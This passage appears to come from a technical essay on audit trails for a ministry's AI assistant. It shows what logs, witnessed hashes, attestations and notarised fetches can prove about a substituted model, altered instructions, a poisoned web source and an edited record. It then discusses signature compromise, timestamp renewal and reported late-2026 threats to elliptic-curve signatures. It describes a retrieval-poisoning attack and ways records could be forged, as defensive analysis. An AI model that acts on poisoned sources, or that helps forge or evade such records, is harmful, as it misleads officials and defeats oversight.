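How much the inquiry can prove depends on which of three records the ministry kept. An ordinary log lists the question, the answer, the model's name, the version of the instructions and the addresses of the eight passages, and the administrator can edit all of it. A witnessed log adds hashes of the instructions and passages, and the ministry registers each entry's hash with outsiders when it makes the entry. The full record also includes the settings and seed, the text the model received, a notary's proof for each web page, and attestations from the ministry's gateway and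 the supplier's server.

In the table, "shows" means the inquiry could establish whether the fault occurred, "narrows" means it could rule out some suspects or explanations, and "silent" means it would learn nothing reliable.

| Fault | Ordinary log | Witnessed log | Full record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substituted model | Silent | Silent | Shows |
| Changed instructions | Silent | Narrows | Shows |
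| Poisoned source | Narrows | Narrows | Narrows |
| Edited record | Silent | Shows | Shows |

**Substituted model.** The model's name in the ordinary log came from a settings file, and the witnessed log proves only that the name was in the entry at ten o'clock. *Signing is for the bad days* (Nesbitt, 2026) similarly argues that a hash can't show that a software package was ever the right one. The full record gives the inquiry two tests. The first is the attestation by the supplier's server that it had loaded the approved weights, although a supplier that controls the server room might have forged this. The second is to have an auditor replay the answer, which at 340 tokens is long enough to tell the approved model from a 4-bit copy. For a subtler change, or a closed model that only its developer can replay, the cell should probably read "narrows".

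**Changed instructions.** An administrator who changed the instructions could have restored the old ones and edited the ordinary log to hide the change. With a witnessed log, the next entry would contain a hash of the new instructions, and nobody could remove it later. But if the administrator had also altered the logging software to keep writing the old hash, the log would preserve that false value. The attested gateway prevents this by hashing the text on its way to the model.

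**Poisoned source.** Even the ordinary log helps here, because it shows which pages to examine and the contributor had no access to it. The administrator could have added an address to that log afterwards to shift the blame, but the witnessed log rules that out. The full record contains the false figure and evidence of its source, but still only narrows the question, because an outdated page would leave the same records as a planted one.

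**Edited record.** The inquiry can use the witnessed log to determine whether the administrator changed the entry after ten o'clock. If the entry still matches its receipt, nobody has changed it since then, and the inquiry can drop that accusation.

### From the briefing's hash to the page

Suppose the ministry kept the full record. The inquiry starts with the copy of the briefing in the minister's office.

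1. An investigator hashes the briefing, searches the run records for the result and finds it in record 81. This requires trust in the hash function but not in any person.
2. Record 81 has the hash a94b. The official's receipt shows that a94b was in the log just after ten o'clock on 10 February, under a root that four of the five witnesses signed. The inquiry trusts that fewer than three of the five were dishonest.
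3. The gateway's signature and attestation show that the approved program wrote the record. The inquiry trusts the processor's maker, the people who guarded the machine and the expert who reviewed the program.
4. The record lists eight passages with their hashes. A national archive holds a second copy of the texts, and its copy of passage 3 matches. It gives the duty as 15 per cent. The inquiry needn't trust the archive, because an altered copy would not match.
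5. The notary's proof shows that the trade website sent passage 3 to the assistant that morning. The inquiry trusts the notary and the certificate authority that vouched for the website.
6. A university laboratory replays the answer and confirms that it came from the approved model. It then runs the model on all 256 subsets of the passages. The model answers 15 per cent in 126 of the 128 subsets that include passage 3 and in none of the others. The inquiry trusts the laboratory, though anyone with the weights and the stored text can repeat the work.
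7. The trading partner's official tariff for that day gives 5 per cent. The inquiry trusts the partner's government, which gained from the mistake, so it also checks what exporters paid that week.

The inquiry can now find that the website sent the assistant a false figure and that this figure caused the wrong answer. The chain rules out the supplier and makes the administrator's involvement unlikely. The inquiry needs the website's own editing history to connect the contributor with the page. If that history shows the contributor's account changing 5 to 15 on the evening of 9 February and back again on 11 February, an innocent mistake looks unlikely, although somebody else may have used the account.

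The finding depends on six outside parties or groups: the witnesses, those behind the attestation, the notary, the certificate authority, the laboratory and the partner's government. If each has a 2 per cent chance of having failed, independently of the others, the probability that the whole chain holds is

$$0.98^6 \approx 0.89$$

The real chances are unknown, but the arithmetic helps the inquiry decide where to look for more evidence. If the notary belonged to one of the ministry's contractors and had a 20 per cent chance of having cheated, the total would fall to about 72 per cent. A second notary, just as likely to have cheated but unconnected with the first, would raise it to about 87 per cent.

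### The same inquiry without the notary

If the assistant fetched the page over an ordinary connection, link 5 is missing, and the inquiry can't prove that the trade website sent the passage giving the duty as 15 per cent. The other six links still hold, so the inquiry can prove that the assistant read the passage, that the record attributed it to the website, and that it caused the answer.

This brings the administrator back under suspicion. Somebody at the ministry could have written a false page, labelled it with the website's address and passed it to the gateway, which would have hashed it the same way as a real one. The contributor can therefore deny any involvement. The inquiry has to change its finding from "the website sent a false figure" to "the assistant received a false figure from a source the inquiry cannot confirm".

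If a web archive's copy from that week showed 15 per cent, it would make up for most of the loss. A copy showing 5 per cent would not clear the contributor, because the archive might have received a different page, or saved the right one before or after the edit.

Losing the witnesses' signatures in link 2, which were fourteen months old when the inquiry opened, would do more damage. Without them, the inquiry could not rule out that somebody had written the whole record, including the passages, in March 2027.

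### How a signature loses its value

A signature stops being good evidence if someone steals the private key or finds a way to compute it from the public key. They can then sign a new document dated 10 February 2026, and it will pass the same check as a genuine one.

Private keys do get stolen. Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) links to an earlier notice that the private keys of eight certificate authorities under the company eMudhra had been compromised. Sigstore's short-lived certificates should limit the damage, but Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* describes a flaw that gave anyone with a single stolen login token permanent signing access.

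A broken signature algorithm is worse than stolen keys. A thief would need keys from four separate witnesses to forge the February root, but if all five witnesses used the same algorithm, anyone who broke it could compute all their private keys from the public ones. They could then build a new tree in which record 81 gives the duty as 5 per cent, and sign its root in all five names. They wouldn't have to break the hash function, because the new tree doesn't need to match the old root. The inquiry would then have two roots for the same moment, both with valid signatures.

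The ministry could reduce this risk by choosing witnesses that use different algorithms. If three used elliptic curves and two used RSA, somebody who could break only elliptic curves could forge only three signatures, one fewer than required.

### Renewing the timestamp in time

A newer signature can protect an older one if it is added early enough. *RFC 4998* (Gondrom, 2007) sets out a standard format for archives that need to do this over decades. The archive timestamps only the root of a hash tree. *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)*, an early draft by Brandner and Hunter (2004), distinguished two kinds of renewal.

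- In a simple renewal, the archive hashes the old timestamp and gets a new timestamp for that hash. This is enough when the signature algorithm is weakening but the hash function is still sound.
- In a hash-tree renewal, the archive hashes the documents again with a stronger function, includes the old timestamps, and gets a new timestamp for the new tree. It needs this when the hash function itself is weakening.

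For a simple renewal, let $R$ be the root, $A$ the old signature algorithm and $B$ the new one. The two timestamps are

$$T_1 = \mathrm{Sign}_A(R, t_1), \qquad T_2 = \mathrm{Sign}_B(H(T_1), t_2)$$

The inquiry checks the timestamps in reverse order. If $B$ is still sound, $T_1$ existed at time $t_2$. If nobody could forge signatures under $A$ before $t_2$, then $T_1$ is genuine and the root existed at $t_1$. The proof holds only if $t_2 < b$, where $b$ is the first day anyone could forge signatures under $A$. IETF's *RFC 4998* likewise requires the new timestamp to be created before the old one is compromised.

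Suppose the ministry renewed its timestamps on 18 December 2026 and forgery became possible in March 2027. A forger could then make a false February timestamp but couldn't get a December renewal for it. If the ministry had waited until 5 April to renew, the new timestamp would prove only that the old one existed by 5 April, and the old one might have been forged before then.

Simple renewal takes almost no work, since one new timestamp on a root covers a full year of the ministry's log. A hash-tree renewal requires rereading every document, which would probably take a computer less than a minute for a year's 2.3 gigabytes of passages. But documents the ministry has deleted can't be reread, so a department that keeps only hashes could not renew them this way. According to Keyfactor, version 1.72 of the cryptographic library Bouncy Castle can do both kinds of renewal, updating timestamps and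 upgrading the hash function.

The difficulty is that $b$ may be a secret. Whoever first breaks an algorithm has good reason not to announce it.

### The warnings of late 2026

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a theoretical quantum attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards, which are meant to resist quantum computers. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said the work did not threaten those standards and that organisations should keep to their existing timetables (Woollacott, 2026, *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*).

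Two days later, the American signals intelligence agency, NSA (2026), warned about older algorithms. It announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use", and told operators of national security systems to speed up their move to post-quantum methods at once. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, report that a joint statement with two other US agencies was calmer and described no "immediate and widespread threat".

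On 3 December the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and separate from Anthropic's paper. He would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He said there was no immediate threat and that he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery. The NCSC called for urgent action but did not change its timetable, which sets a deadline of the end of 2030 for the most important systems.

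Outsiders have tried to identify the algorithms from the NSA advisory's list of algorithms that operators should look for. The list includes EdDSA, a family of signature schemes, and all elliptic curves except P-384 and P-521 for the most common uses. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought. These include P-256 and Ed25519, both widely used for signatures. He notes that the advisory doesn't list RSA and even allows 2,048-bit RSA in some older systems.

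Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure. The NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA keys of at least 3,072 bits, so he would expect to see them in the advisory with or without a new attack. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, thinks the earlier guidance doesn't easily explain why the NSA would tolerate 2,048-bit RSA but not P-256, which experts had rated about as strong as 3,072-bit RSA. He also offers an innocent explanation, that some old software can use only the shorter RSA keys.

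Google's response makes Valsorda's reading more likely. From 15 March 2027, Chrome will reject website certificates if any certificate authority in the chain above them uses a P-256 key. About one in four unexpired certificates has such an authority above it, according to *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* (Hurst, 2026). But Chrome will still accept P-256 for a website's own key for now, which suggests that an attack takes substantial resources.

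Other evidence is mixed. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, who had received a briefing and advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Experts interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Denis (2026), whose signing tool uses Ed25519, wrote in *Minisign 2 is here* on 4 December that nobody had proved a practical attack on Ed25519.

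For the ministry's records, the position in early December 2026 was roughly this:

| What protects the record | Public position |
|---|---|
| Hash functions, such as SHA-256 | The NSA's list names none |
| P-256 and Ed25519 signatures | On the NSA's list, but no agency has said that anyone can forge them |
| 2,048-bit RSA signatures | Acceptable in some older systems |
| P-384 and 3,072-bit RSA signatures | A stopgap |
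| ML-DSA signatures, which use lattices | The recommended replacement |

The first row offers some reassurance about Merkle trees and hash chains, but the agencies have published too little to establish that they are secure. The NSA's list contains only public-key methods. If the ministry renews its timestamps, it could get one signed with ML-DSA and another with 3,072-bit RSA, so that a forger would have to break both.

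Hardware is harder to fix. The NSA warns that the algorithms behind firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust may be difficult to update during a device's lifetime. Garrett reports that most security chips more than a couple of years old support only P-256 and 2,048-bit RSA. The ministry can't change the algorithm on such a chip, but it can put a newer timestamp on the attestations the chip has already signed.

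### What the inquiry can still use

Suppose the witnesses signed the February root with Ed25519 and the ministry never renewed the signatures. In April 2027 the inquiry has to ask who could have forged them. If Whitehouse is right that only states are likely to exploit the discovery, the website's contributor and the administrator almost certainly couldn't have. The signatures would still be evidence against both of them, but weaker evidence against the trading partner, which gained from the false figure and might have a state's resources.

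The inquiry could also ask the witnesses directly instead of relying on their signatures. A witness that kept its own dated list of roots can read out the February root over the telephone, and the inquiry can check record 81 against it using only hashes. Witnesses don't have to keep such a list, so the ministry should have asked them to in advance. The list is small, since a year of hourly roots takes up about 280 kilobytes.

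The notary's proof raises a different problem, because Chrome's rule applies to certificates regardless of when they were issued. If the trade website's certificate chained to a P-256 authority in February 2026, a checking program that applies the same rule in April 2027 will reject it, and link 5 will appear to fail. As with a revoked attestation key, the inquiry should apply the rules in force on 10 February 2026, but it also needs evidence that the proof dates from then. A timestamp renewed in December 2026 would help, provided nobody could forge the notary's signature before that renewal.
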